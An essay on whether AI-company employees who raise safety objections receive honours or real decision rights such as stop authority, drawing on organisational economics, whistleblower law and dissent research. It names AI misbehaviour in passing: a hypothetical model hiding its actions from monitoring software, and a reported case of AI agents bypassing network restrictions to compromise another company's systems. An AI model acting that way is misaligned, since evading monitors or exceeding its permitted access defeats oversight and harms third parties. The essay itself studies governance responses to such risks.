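# Recognition and decision rights for employees who raise safety objections

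## What recognition and decision rights each give an objector

An objector is an employee of an artificial intelligence company who concludes that something the company is doing, or is about to do, is unsafe, and tells their managers so. A company that wants to treat objectors well can offer them recognition, meaning praise, awards, status or a respected role in return for having objected. It can also offer a decision right, an assigned power to settle a question, which others must follow until someone properly overrules it. A company that gives one need not give the other, so recognition may end up taking the place of decision rights. This matters most in the training and release of advanced AI models, where a mistake could be very large and hard to reverse.

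In an invented case, Ines, an engineer at an AI company, has spent four months testing a new model that the company plans to release in seven days. In her tests, the model occasionally hides what it is doing from the software that monitors it. She believes the release should wait until somebody understands why. Her managers think the behaviour is rare and the safeguards are adequate. The rights Ines holds determine what she can make happen before the release.

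### Six rungs

Ines ranks these rights on a ladder with six rungs. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, used eight rungs to rank the ways American cities involved poor residents in urban renewal and antipoverty programmes, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. On the fifth rung, placation, the ground rules let residents advise but "retain for the powerholders the continued right to decide". Arnstein conceded that in real life there might be 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries.

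At the lowest level, Ines's director praises her in front of the team, and the company gives her an award for candour at the end of the year. She has no power over what happens on Thursday, but she may still influence it. Arnstein reports that planners in Denver assumed residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. When residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents changed the plan because they were right and the planners were willing to listen, which Ines can hope for but can't count on.

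At the next level, the company may not punish the objector. She can enforce that protection or get compensation if the company violates it, but the company can still release the model. Even this protection is hard to secure. Ordinary American whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the risks AI employees wanted to warn about in 2024 were not yet illegal. The paper also describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI denied that the firing was connected to her objection, and almost nobody in her position could prove that it was.

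California has gone further with SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the largest models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, and it reverses the burden of proof if they sue over retaliation. A catastrophic danger means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The law does not cover contractors, and it caps the fine for retaliation at $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages. Ines, who has watched a model hide things in a test, would have to judge whether she has reasonable cause to believe the model poses a danger on that scale.

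A right to a written answer lets Ines make somebody put reasons on paper. A dissent channel is an official route for sending disagreement to senior people, usually with a promised reply, and SB 53 requires something close to one. Large developers must run an anonymous internal process. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must also give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. Ines has only a week, so a faster answer would be worth more to her, especially one with a name on it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record every serious challenge, and who overrode it, before they act on a decision. If the company records the challenge only after acting, the record shows that managers heard Ines, but not whether her objection could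 have changed anything.

A right to escalate to the board lets an objector choose who hears the objection. This is a real gain because the directors can overrule the chief executive, but they can also decide not to act. SB 53 requires companies to share disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly (leaving out any officer or director whom the employee accuses), but a quarterly report would probably reach the board after the launch. Going outside the company might not help either. LawAI notes that the state office that receives companies' incident reports has no clear power to make a company change course, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

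Ines can move the release date on her own authority only on the fifth rung. If the company's rules let her hold a release for ten working days, she can postpone Thursday's launch even if her director disagrees. That gives the board time to meet and other engineers time to repeat her tests. But when the ten days end, the model ships unless someone with more power has come to agree with her.

If an objector has the right to stop a launch, the launch stays off until somebody decides to resume it. American rules for offshore oil and gas work, reproduced in full in FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, are a detailed example. Operators must grant all personnel the authority to stop work, without fear of reprisal, when they see an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone notified to stop work must do so immediately. Work resumes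 when one designated person on the facility determines that the danger is absent, and that decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable.

So even at the top, the objector does not make the final decision. But the launch now stays off by default if an email goes unanswered or a meeting deadlocks. The top two rungs are both stop rights, which are decision rights limited to halting or delaying an action, so neither would let Ines choose what the company builds instead. An AI company would also need to change the offshore wording before using it, because it requires imminent danger, and a model that hides things from its monitors may cause harm months later, or never.

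### Speaking up and deciding

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action", and power as the assurance that the decision will be operative. By that definition, the four lower rungs give Ines no decision right over the release, though the third and fourth let her settle smaller questions, such as whether the board hears about it. "Right" has no moral content here, so Ines could have every moral claim to be heeded and still hold no decision right. She could also have formal authority without much real authority, if she holds a decision right on paper but has little actual control.

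Jensen and Meckling were mainly concerned with who should hold decision rights. Decisions go better when the same person has both the knowledge and the authority. A firm can pass the knowledge to the person with authority, as when Ines writes a memo, or give authority to the person with the knowledge, as a stop right does. Memos work well for knowledge that is easy to convey. What someone learns from watching one model misbehave for four months is probably harder to convey, especially within a week. The same framework also gives reasons against handing over authority. People may use decision rights for their own ends, so the firm needs checks on them, and the knowledge relevant to a launch is spread across many people. Ines knows the model but may not know what another team did to the safeguards last month.

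Her memo is an example of voice, which means speaking up at work to change something rather than staying silent or leaving. *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice* (Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison, 2020) traces the idea to the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book on exit, voice and loyalty, and describes two fields whose researchers have since barely read each other's work. Scholars of organisational behaviour study individuals who informally bring suggestions and concerns to a manager, and mostly assume that staff and managers want the same things. Scholars of industrial relations study unions, works councils and grievance procedures, and assume that the two sides' interests differ. Anyone using this literature has to check which kind of voice a study measured, because staff can talk freely to their managers and still have no formal say.

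### Launch decisions and scaling decisions

An AI company trains a model by running a very large computation over a body of data, then tests and adjusts the model before letting people use it. A scaling decision is a decision to start, continue or enlarge the training of a more capable model. A launch decision is a decision to release a model to users or to start using it inside the company.

Internal use belongs in that definition because a model can cause harm before customers have access to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. A veto over public releases would not have covered this. California's SB 53 also addresses internal use. According to the digest published by CalMatters, the bill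 includes a mechanism for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use.

Most launches and training runs endanger nobody. The relevant ones are what Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, calls high risk decisions, where there are reasonable arguments that one of the options carries some risk of disaster. Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, predicts that AI companies will face a number of such decisions as their systems grow more capable.

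Objectors will often face these decisions early. "A release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions," Rosenbacke and colleagues write. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. At Ines's company, somebody may also have decided in the spring to continue training when the first odd logs turned up. By launch week the company has spent the money and told customers the date, so an objector who can stop only the launch has to ask for the most expensive stop. The list of stop points that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose therefore starts with training runs above a stated amount of computing, then goes on to releases above a stated level of capability and to letting agents operate outside a sandbox, a closed test environment.

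The step at which an objector enters a decision also matters. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides decisions into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. A research group might propose a new training run, executives approve it, engineers carry it out, and the board later judge how the executives did. Ines works at implementation, but a stop right also gives her a small part of ratification, the power to say no.

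Fama and Jensen argue that where managers do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions, organisations survive partly by separating the people who propose and carry out a decision from those who approve and monitor it. Ines's stop right preserves that separation because she cannot approve anything alone. However, their argument concerns the people who carry an organisation's financial risk, and does not consider people outside the organisation whom a bad launch might injure.

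### Three hypotheses

Recognition may substitute for decision rights, because a company that honours its objectors more has less need to let them decide. Recognition may instead help produce decision rights, as honoured objectors gain allies and standing until people trust them with a veto. Or the two may be unrelated, with decision rights coming from accidents, lawsuits and statutes whether or not the company gives awards.

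Arnstein gives examples of inclusion substituting for power and of inclusion leading to a demand for it. Some mayors boasted in private of hiring militant Black leaders to muzzle them. In New Haven, officials held a public meeting where residents voted on questions such as whether they favoured a health clinic. After a long history of similar exercises, this hollow form of inclusion drove residents to demand control of the programme, out of anger rather than trust. Arnstein chose these cases to illustrate a typology, so they show that both outcomes occur but not how often.

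If recognition substitutes for decision rights, then after a company creates an award or gives a well-known critic an advisory post, objectors should ask for less power, or managers should refuse their requests and point to the award. If recognition helps objectors gain rights, companies that honour them should later grant those rights more often than similar companies that don't. If the two are unrelated, a change in one should not affect the other.

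Counting the companies that have both recognition and decision rights would give only weak evidence that one affects the other, because executives who care about safety may grant both awards and stop rights. The order of events is better evidence. Better still would be a case where recognition changed for some outside reason, such as a new chief executive scrapping every staff award, and researchers could see whether objectors then pressed for more power.

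Saunders describes the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The draft did not rule out releasing a model at the highest level of risk. After several employees objected, the company added a commitment not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk. The chief executive remained the main decision-maker and could override the safety advisory group. This could be seen as a concession that left power where it was, or as a first written limit on that power that might lead to others. Saunders adds that many or all of the employees who spoke up later left. Their departures are some evidence that the concession had not satisfied them, but people leave jobs for many reasons, and Saunders also cites the company's secret non-disparagement agreements.

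### Two meanings of "stand in for"

The substitution hypothesis can mean two things. Recognition could satisfy objectors enough that they stop asking for power, or it could lead the company to hold back unsafe launches even though objectors lack the power to stop them.

Suppose Ines gets her award, feels heard and drops the matter, and the model ships with the fault in it. She has accepted recognition in place of power, and nobody is any safer. Now suppose the award raises her standing so much that the next time she says "wait", the chief executive waits. She still has no right to stop anything, and may resent that, but her reputation has the effect of a veto for as long as this chief executive, or the next one, cares what she thinks.

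Surveys of objectors, or a tally of how often they ask for a vote on launches, can show whether recognition quiets people, but finding out whether it protects anyone requires looking at what the company did. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the most useful measure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to use a stop. They distrust a count of stops alone because frequent stops may mean vigilant supervisors or poor work earlier in the process. The changed decisions also need to be judged on their merits, since objectors are sometimes wrong and a delay can be a mistake.

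When objectors stop asking for a veto, it is hard to tell why. They may have found that the chief executive listens, or they may have accepted their awards and given up. A survey of their satisfaction could give the same result in either case. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the objectors had warned about and what the company then did.

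## Theories of recognition, informal influence and formal authority

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways the people who run an organisation learn that something has gone wrong. Members or customers can leave, or they can complain, and Hirschman was mainly interested in how one affects the other. A complaint has more force when the person complaining might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives complaints time to work, provided the loyal member might still leave eventually.

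Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* restates this as a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. Leaving is costly, and leaders can prevent it by choosing a policy that members can live with. Voice here means the ability to take part in setting policy. It is also costly, but it earns members a share of what the two sides save when nobody leaves. Suppose Ines's resignation would cost her company 40, and the smallest concession that would keep her costs 10. Without voice, she gets only that concession and the company keeps the other 30, but with voice she can bargain for part of the 30. Either way, her threat to leave won't delay the launch if a delay would cost the company 500, because losing her would cost it only 40.

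Some scholars have concluded from models of this kind that people have power only if they can leave easily. Schoppa disagrees in *Taking Voice Seriously*, arguing that people who can't easily leave have more reason to act together. On that view, a hundred engineers who all plan to stay could put more pressure on a company than one engineer with a better offer elsewhere.

### The domesticated dissenter

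Hirschman also asked why so few senior American officials had resigned in protest over the Vietnam War, and drew on Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). According to the Overseas Press Club, which gave the essay a prize, Thomson was a special assistant at the State Department from 1961 to 1964 and then spent two years on the National Security Council staff. Thomson and several people around him doubted the war. By his account, their colleagues neutralised them by making them feel at home.

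Thomson calls the way officials treated colleagues who doubted the Vietnam War the domestication of dissenters. It met two needs, the doubter's wish to stay in the group and everyone else's wish for a clear conscience. Thomson's own boss called him his "favorite dove", which he admits gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance. He also repeats a story that President Johnson used to greet another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and they asked for his views from time to time as the war escalated. Thomson assumes that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had given the case for restraint a full hearing.

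Hirschman argued that people lose influence once they have the official role of dissenter, because everyone knows in advance what they will say and can discount it. By agreeing to be team players, they have also given up their strongest means of influence, the threat to resign in protest.

The discount can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that one launch in ten is dangerous, and that Ines objects to 80% of the dangerous launches and 10% of the safe ones. When she objects, the chance that the launch is dangerous rises from 10% to 47%, which would lead most directors to investigate. Then the company appoints her its official sceptic, and she comes to think her job is to object to nearly everything. She now objects to 95% of dangerous launches and 90% of safe ones. She catches more of the dangerous launches than before, but her objection raises the chance of danger only from 10% to 10.5%,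 which gives her director almost no reason to listen.

That calculation assumes the director hears only a yes or a no. If Ines brings logs that another engineer can check, how often she has objected before matters much less. The official role should therefore most weaken objections that rest on judgement. Ball's objections largely rested on judgement, because he could not prove how the next three years of the war would go.

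Dissenters can also hold back their own objections to protect their influence, which Thomson calls the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable asset in Washington was a reputation for being effective, and the most ominous thing colleagues could whisper was "I'm afraid Charlie's beginning to lose his effectiveness". So officials gave way on today's issue to keep their influence over the next one, and some very senior people whose place in history was secure stayed quiet rather than lose their connection with power. The same reasoning kept them from resigning, because by staying they might at least prevent a few bad things. Hirschman saw another reason to stay when the harm is public, since people who leave are still affected by it. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, and an engineer who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever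 it releases.

Thomson is one witness, and he was on the losing side of the argument he describes. He concedes that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Johnson may also have heard Ball out, understood him and disagreed, in which case the devil's advocate role made no difference. To show that the role weakened Ball, a historian would need some idea of how Johnson would have responded to the same objections from an official without that role.

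### Burdens without power

As opposition to the war grew, the White House also gave the doubters Thomson describes much of the job of answering critics, on the theory that people with doubts were best at soothing others who had them. According to Thomson, a senior colleague with a decade's experience of Indochina spent about three quarters of his time on public relations, drafting replies to prominent critics and receiving delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. The doubters were told to keep such visitors away from the busy people who made policy. In September 1965 Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title.

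Twenty years earlier, the sociologist Philip Selznick had called this kind of arrangement co-optation, which means bringing people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability. In formal co-optation, the newcomers share the burdens and public appearance of power, but not the power itself. They sit on the committee, sign the document and explain the decision to their friends. An AI company could do the same by putting a well-known critic in charge of explaining its launches.

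Selznick developed his account of co-optation by studying the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress set up in 1933 to build dams, power stations and waterways in a poor region of the South. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives a group a visible role but little real power. Selznick also found an informal kind, in which the agency quietly gave a real say to local groups strong enough to endanger it. Farm organisations and agricultural colleges gained influence over the agency's farm policy this way.

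If Selznick is right, an organisation shares real power with objectors who can hurt it and gives the rest only ceremonial roles. Ines on her own would get a seat on a panel. If forty engineers whom the company can't replace were ready to leave with her, she might get a say over the release date, perhaps without a title. A count of awards and advisory posts would then miss the most influential objectors, because nobody announces that kind of influence.

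*Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the agency's early years, challenges Selznick's case by putting more weight on the political conflicts of the New Deal and on what it calls ruthless domination. Some opponents of a policy are defeated without being absorbed.

Co-optation assumes that the objector is a threat, but a company might set up the same committees with no objector in mind, as Meyer and Rowan (1977) explain in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organisations adopt many formal structures because others have come to regard them as the mark of a properly run organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. The structures may not suit the actual work, so the organisation keeps them but lets the work proceed differently, which is called decoupling. An AI company might create a safety committee because investors, legislators and job applicants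 expect one, and then make its launch decisions in a different meeting.

The committee's members and the executive who set it up may sincerely believe in it. Meyer and Rowan's argument applies to formal powers as much as to awards. A company can adopt a stop right for the same reasons it adopts a prize for candour, and can keep it just as separate from actual decision-making. Putting the right in writing therefore may not give employees any influence over decisions.

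Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test that would catch some of this. They ask companies to publish who owns each consequential decision, when the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested in front of independent observers. In their view, a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". The test is not conclusive, because a company could stage a drill on a day when it would lose nothing by stopping. But a drill does show that people know whom to call and that the machinery halts.

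### Real authority without formal authority

In the theories discussed so far, subordinates without decision rights have very little say. Economists have a more hopeful account, in which these subordinates decide a great deal because their superiors don't know enough to overrule them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard model.

A superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. There are at least three candidates, which look identical until somebody investigates. For Ines's company they might be releasing the model now, releasing it after a repair, and releasing it to a few customers. Each side can spend effort to find out what the projects would yield. The symbols are:

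- **E** is the probability that the superior learns what every project yields, and **e** is the same probability for the subordinate.
- **B** is the profit the superior gets from the project that is best for the superior.
- **b** is the private benefit the subordinate gets from the project that is best for the subordinate. It can include career prospects, new skills or less disagreeable work.
- **α** is the fraction of B that the superior can expect if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. It is above 0 and at most 1.
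- **β** is the fraction of b that the subordinate can expect if the superior's favourite goes ahead, within the same limits.
- **gₚ(E)** and **gₐ(e)** are what the effort of finding out costs the superior and the subordinate. Both rise more and more steeply.

When the superior holds formal authority, the payoffs uₚ (superior) and uₐ (subordinate) are:

uₚ = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − gₚ(E)

uₐ = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − gₐ(e)

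The first term in each line covers the case where the superior learns the projects' payoffs and picks the project that suits the superior best. The subordinate gets whatever payoff that project happens to give them. The second term covers the case where only the subordinate learns the payoffs. The subordinate proposes their favourite project, and the superior approves it because its expected payoff to the superior is positive, while a project chosen blindly might be disastrous. The subordinate then has real authority, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e.

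Suppose B and b are both 100, α and β are both 0.5, and the subordinate finds out with probability 0.8. The figures below are illustrative and leave out the cost of effort.

| Chance that the superior is informed (E) | Chance that the subordinate's proposal decides | Superior's payoff | Subordinate's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 55 | 72.5 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 85 | 57.5 |
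| 1 | 0% | 100 | 50 |

The subordinate's knowledge and rights are the same in every row. Only the superior's knowledge changes, and this change moves the subordinate from deciding most of the time to never deciding.

A subordinate who expects the superior to look into everything also has less reason to investigate, and a superior who can rely on the subordinate has less reason to check. Suppose the effort each side needs is 100 times the square of its probability of finding out. The superior then ends up informed with probability 0.43 and the subordinate with probability 0.29, and the subordinate's proposal decides 16% of the time. If the superior gets busier, so that finding out takes twice as much effort, the superior's probability of being informed falls to 0.20, the subordinate's rises to 0.40, and the subordinate's share of decisions doubles to 32%. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm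 does best to overload its managers somewhat, because this commits them not to interfere, whereas a manager's promise to spend the time on leisure would not be believable.

Giving the subordinate the formal right has a similar effect. With the original costs, the probabilities swap, so the subordinate finds out with probability 0.43 and the superior with 0.29. An engineer who can hold a release has more reason to spend four months testing it. But the superior's payoff, after the cost of effort, falls from 32.7 to 29.6, so in this example a superior who cares only about profit would keep the right.

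Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to hand over decisions that matter little to the superior and a lot to the subordinate, such as the subordinate's clothes and hair. A launch matters a great deal to superiors, which suggests that AI companies will be slow to give up that decision voluntarily. Aghion and Tirole make an exception for orders that employees find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river, and say that contracts or the law should protect people from having to obey them. That protection would let Ines refuse to work on the release, but her director could give the work to somebody else.

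### Why the model flatters objectors

In the model, a superior who knows nothing takes no action and waits for a proposal. But when a director has a launch date, the launch is already under way and will go ahead if the director knows nothing. The director's lack of information therefore works against Ines if she can't convince anybody in the week she has.

Who makes a proposal also matters. Aghion and Tirole show that superiors check less when a decision is urgent, and remark that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve the annual report. Urgency therefore gives real authority to whoever made the proposal, which in launch week is the product team.

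A footnote in the paper suggests a remedy for cases where the superior knows that one of the projects would do serious damage, but not which one, and can verify the subordinate's evidence. The superior can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the damaging project. A board could treat launches the same way without understanding the model. The product team would have to show that the hiding behaviour is harmless, instead of Ines having to show that it is dangerous. Ines would have no new right, but her four months of logs would be very hard to dismiss.

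A subordinate may also have reason to withhold information that would make it easier for the superior to investigate. In the model, a subordinate without formal authority gains from sharing such information only if β is larger than e. If β is 0.5 and e is 0.8, the subordinate does better to keep quiet, because a better-informed superior will overrule more often. A subordinate who holds the formal right never loses by sharing. So a company that wants to hear everything its engineers know has a reason to give them some authority, at least where their aims differ from the managers'. Where aims are close, the problem goes away. If Ines believes that her director would delay the launch on understanding the logs, she should explain them as well as she can. Her influence then comes from persuasion and doesn't depend on the director being uninformed.

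### Influence on loan

Aghion and Tirole assume that a firm can give a subordinate a right that the superior can't take back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue instead, in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, that formal authority exists only at the top of an organisation and everyone else has decision rights on loan, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. A boss can promise not to overrule, but no court will enforce the promise, so it lasts only as long as the boss finds it worth keeping.

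The promise holds as long as the gain from overruling once is no larger than the value of continuing the arrangement. Suppose that letting Ines hold releases brings her company benefits worth 20 a year, because engineers look harder for faults and good people stay. At a discount rate of 20% a year, meaning that 120 next year is worth 100 today, receiving 20 a year indefinitely is worth 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100. If Ines holds a release and the delay costs 60, the company would gain 60 by overruling her but lose the arrangement, worth 100, so it respects her objection, but it overrules her if the delay costs 500.

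By then she may have held five small releases, and everyone at the company, including Ines, may sincerely believe that she has a veto. They have no warning that the condition may fail until the expensive case arrives. Her record of respected objections shows only that the largest of them cost less than the arrangement was worth.

The 100 also drops to 40 if there is a one in five chance each year that the arrangement will end anyway, because Ines leaves or a new chief executive arrives. The company then overrules the objection that costs 60 as well. A company that thinks the next two years will decide whether it survives in effect has a very high discount rate. And if executives believe that one particular model will settle who wins the industry, there may be no later rounds in which a reputation would be useful. Aghion and Tirole reach a related conclusion with a different argument. A patient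 superior who deals with many subordinates can build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, and will actually leave the lesser ones to them, but such restraint isn't credible in a one-time relationship.

Baker and colleagues compare settings in which the boss has different information, and find that this also affects which promises the boss can keep. A boss who knows exactly what an objection will cost is most tempted to break a promise when that cost is highest, while one who must decide without knowing can weigh only the average cost.

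These sums leave out people outside the company. Suppose the launch that Ines wants to hold back would do 5,000 of damage to strangers. If the company pays for none of it, its gain from overruling her is still 500. If lawsuits would make it pay 450, the gain falls to 50 and the objection stands, although Ines has no more authority than before. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* treats authority as the right to take decisions that impose costs on others in an organisation, and concludes that control should go to the party with the highest stake. The paper is about stakes inside the organisation, but if the same reasoning were applied to a launch that could injure the public, people outside the company would have the largest claim to control.

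A company can also strengthen the loan of authority by making the subordinate's decisions expensive to overrule. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts first and the superior can reverse the action only at a cost. Suppose the director needs a board vote and a signed public statement to lift Ines's hold, and these cost the company 200. Holds that cost less than 200 then survive even without goodwill. The hold that costs 500 would still be lifted unless an outside body could punish the company for lifting it. A stop right in a statute has that backing, but one in company policy depends on the people who can amend the policy. Even a right held at the top of a company can fail, as when the OpenAI board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and he was back within days.

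### What an honour tells people

In *Honours versus Money* (2017), the economists Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus argue that awards can guide employees, who often can't tell what their leaders want because leaders say they value many things. A public award to one person for one kind of conduct shows everyone else what the leader values, gives them an example to copy, and can change what colleagues regard as normal. Awards also suit conduct that is hard to specify in a contract, such as speaking up about a danger that nobody has foreseen.

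On this account the award reaches people other than its recipient. Thomson's boss called him a favourite dove in private, and no junior official learned from it that doubt was welcome. If Ines's chief executive praises her in front of two thousand employees for delaying a release, an engineer on another team may report something the following month that would otherwise have stayed in a notebook. Managers may learn from it too, and hesitate before sidelining the next objector. (Experiments on whether awards do change behaviour are a separate matter from the theory.)

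A signal is informative only if somebody who didn't mean it would be unwilling to send it. A plaque costs almost nothing, so a chief executive who intends never to delay a launch can award one as easily as a chief executive who would. Honouring someone whose objection lost the company time or money is a stronger signal. Honouring someone who held up a release for two weeks over what turned out to be a false alarm is stronger still, because it invites more delays, and an executive who wanted fewer would be unlikely to do it. An award to somebody the company then overruled is harder to interpret. It might express real regret, or it might be meant to keep the objector quiet about the launch.

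Frey and Gallus also observe that accepting an award creates a bond with the giver, to whom the recipient then owes some loyalty. Most employers see this as an advantage, but it comes close to what Hirschman feared, because an objector who has accepted an award from the chief executive may find it harder to resign in protest later.

### Where the accounts part

When authority is loaned, recognition can either increase Ines's influence or replace it. In the example where the arrangement is worth 100 to the company, a public award might make overruling her more embarrassing, so that doing so would cost another 50 in lost trust. The company would then respect objections that cost up to 150. But the award might instead make Ines and her colleagues feel so well treated that they keep working just as hard after the company overrules her. The company would then lose less of the arrangement's benefit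 by overruling her. If that loss falls from 20 a year to 8, the arrangement is worth only 40, and the company will overrule the objection that costs 60. In both cases, it will overrule the objection that costs 500.

Which view is right depends largely on how colleagues react when an honoured objector is overruled. If they are angrier than they would have been over somebody unknown, that would support Frey and Gallus, whereas if they say that the company at least listened, that would support Thomson. Their reaction probably depends on temperament and on whether they can see what the company did with the objection, since people who learn only that Ines won a prize can't tell that she was overruled.

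The type of evidence also matters. An honoured objector who brings tests that others can repeat is hard to discount even after she becomes predictable, but one who offers a considered view about where the technology is heading can be treated as Ball was. This is a problem for AI because some of the most serious worries concern systems that don't exist yet and so can't be tested.

Counting how often managers overrule their subordinates can help show which account fits a given company, but Aghion and Tirole warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because people don't make proposals they know will fail. Thomson's officials, who kept quiet to preserve their effectiveness for later, would rarely have been overruled. Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at whom the final decisions benefit and whose support people in the organisation seek. If the product managers come to Ines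 two months before a release to ask what would satisfy her, she has real authority, even if she has never won a dispute.

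## Experiments on being heard, being honoured and holding the decision

Thomson assumed that George Ball felt good after arguing against the war, although his colleagues went on escalating it. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested something similar in a laboratory. An experimenter set undergraduates a goal for how many class schedules to produce. Some students gave their opinion of the goal before the experimenter settled it. Others gave theirs afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and the rest had no chance to comment. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke.

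Outside a laboratory, voice and influence usually come together, so an employee who is content after speaking up may have got something she wanted, or still hope to. The students who spoke too late could not change the goal, but they had a higher opinion of the procedure than students who had said nothing. This is the most direct experimental evidence that voice can satisfy people without giving them influence. The usual explanation is that people take being asked as a sign that whoever is in charge thinks they are worth listening to. But the students who spoke in time were even more satisfied, so the prospect of influence also mattered.

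If Ines's director fixed the release date on Monday and spent an hour on Tuesday listening to her objections, Ines would probably think better of the company than if nobody had asked her. A manager who practises pseudo voice, asking for opinions with no intention of taking them into account, could get the same benefit until the staff caught on. However, the students rated fairness, and nobody offered them control over the next goal to see whether they still wanted it. Ines could find the hearing fair and still ask for the right to stop a release.

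Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed 45 samples and found that fair procedures matter most to people when the outcome is bad for them. A company therefore gains most from hearing an objector out when it is about to overrule her. The review also cites research in which the fairness of the outcome affected people's satisfaction with the result more than the fairness of the procedure did, but the procedure had more effect on their opinion of the institution. So Ines might still think well of the company even if she goes on believing that the release is a mistake.

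### When speaking keeps failing

Being heard can also leave people less satisfied. In experiments that Robert Folger began publishing in 1977, participants worked for pay that somebody else divided, to their disadvantage. Some could tell that person what they thought a fair division would be, and others could not. Having a say often made people more satisfied even when the pay stayed poor, which Folger called the fair process effect. But Folger, Rosenfield, Grove and Corkran (1979) found that when participants learned that a peer also considered the division unfair, those who had been able to speak were less satisfied than those who had not. They called this the frustration effect.

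One likely reason is that people without a say can blame the rules, while people who spoke several times and got nothing know that somebody heard their request and turned it down. A peer's agreement also makes it harder for them to conclude that they asked for too much.

Later researchers have found the fair process effect much more often than the frustration effect, so a single hearing will usually calm people. But Lind's students faced only one decision, whereas Ines may object to three releases in a year and talk in between with engineers who think she was right each time. Her situation is much closer to Folger's conditions. If the company overrules her every time, the hearings may eventually do the company more harm than good, though the experiments don't show how many refusals that would take.

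### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

A hearing could change what the listeners think even if it does nothing for the objector. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group to people who were asked to disagree.

Spirituality & Health (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each read arguments that she believed came from other participants, though the researchers had written them all in advance. On the first ballot, she learned that two others also favoured a low award, while a third, B, either agreed or argued for a high one. When B dissented, participants learned either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical either way, so only participants' beliefs about B could make a difference.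 Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted the thoughts and separated original ideas from paraphrases of what participants had read.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) set out to extend earlier work in which a devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to think of more support for the view they already held. Perhaps people doubted that the advocate meant it. The 2001 experiment therefore compared a sincere dissenter, who had not been assigned the role, with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew agreed with the assigned position, one they knew disagreed, and one whose opinion they didn't know. The researchers judged the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates.

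The devil's advocate who agreed with the assigned position was in much the same situation as Ball, whose colleagues knew he doubted the war. If the result applies to governments, giving Ball the role weakened his arguments even though he believed them. Hirschman thought that official dissenters lose influence because they become predictable. The advocate in the experiment had no time to become predictable, so the role itself may account for some of the lost influence. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that a real challenge to a unanimous majority frees the others to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. On that view, Ines's objection could improve the discussion even if the launch turns out to be safe.

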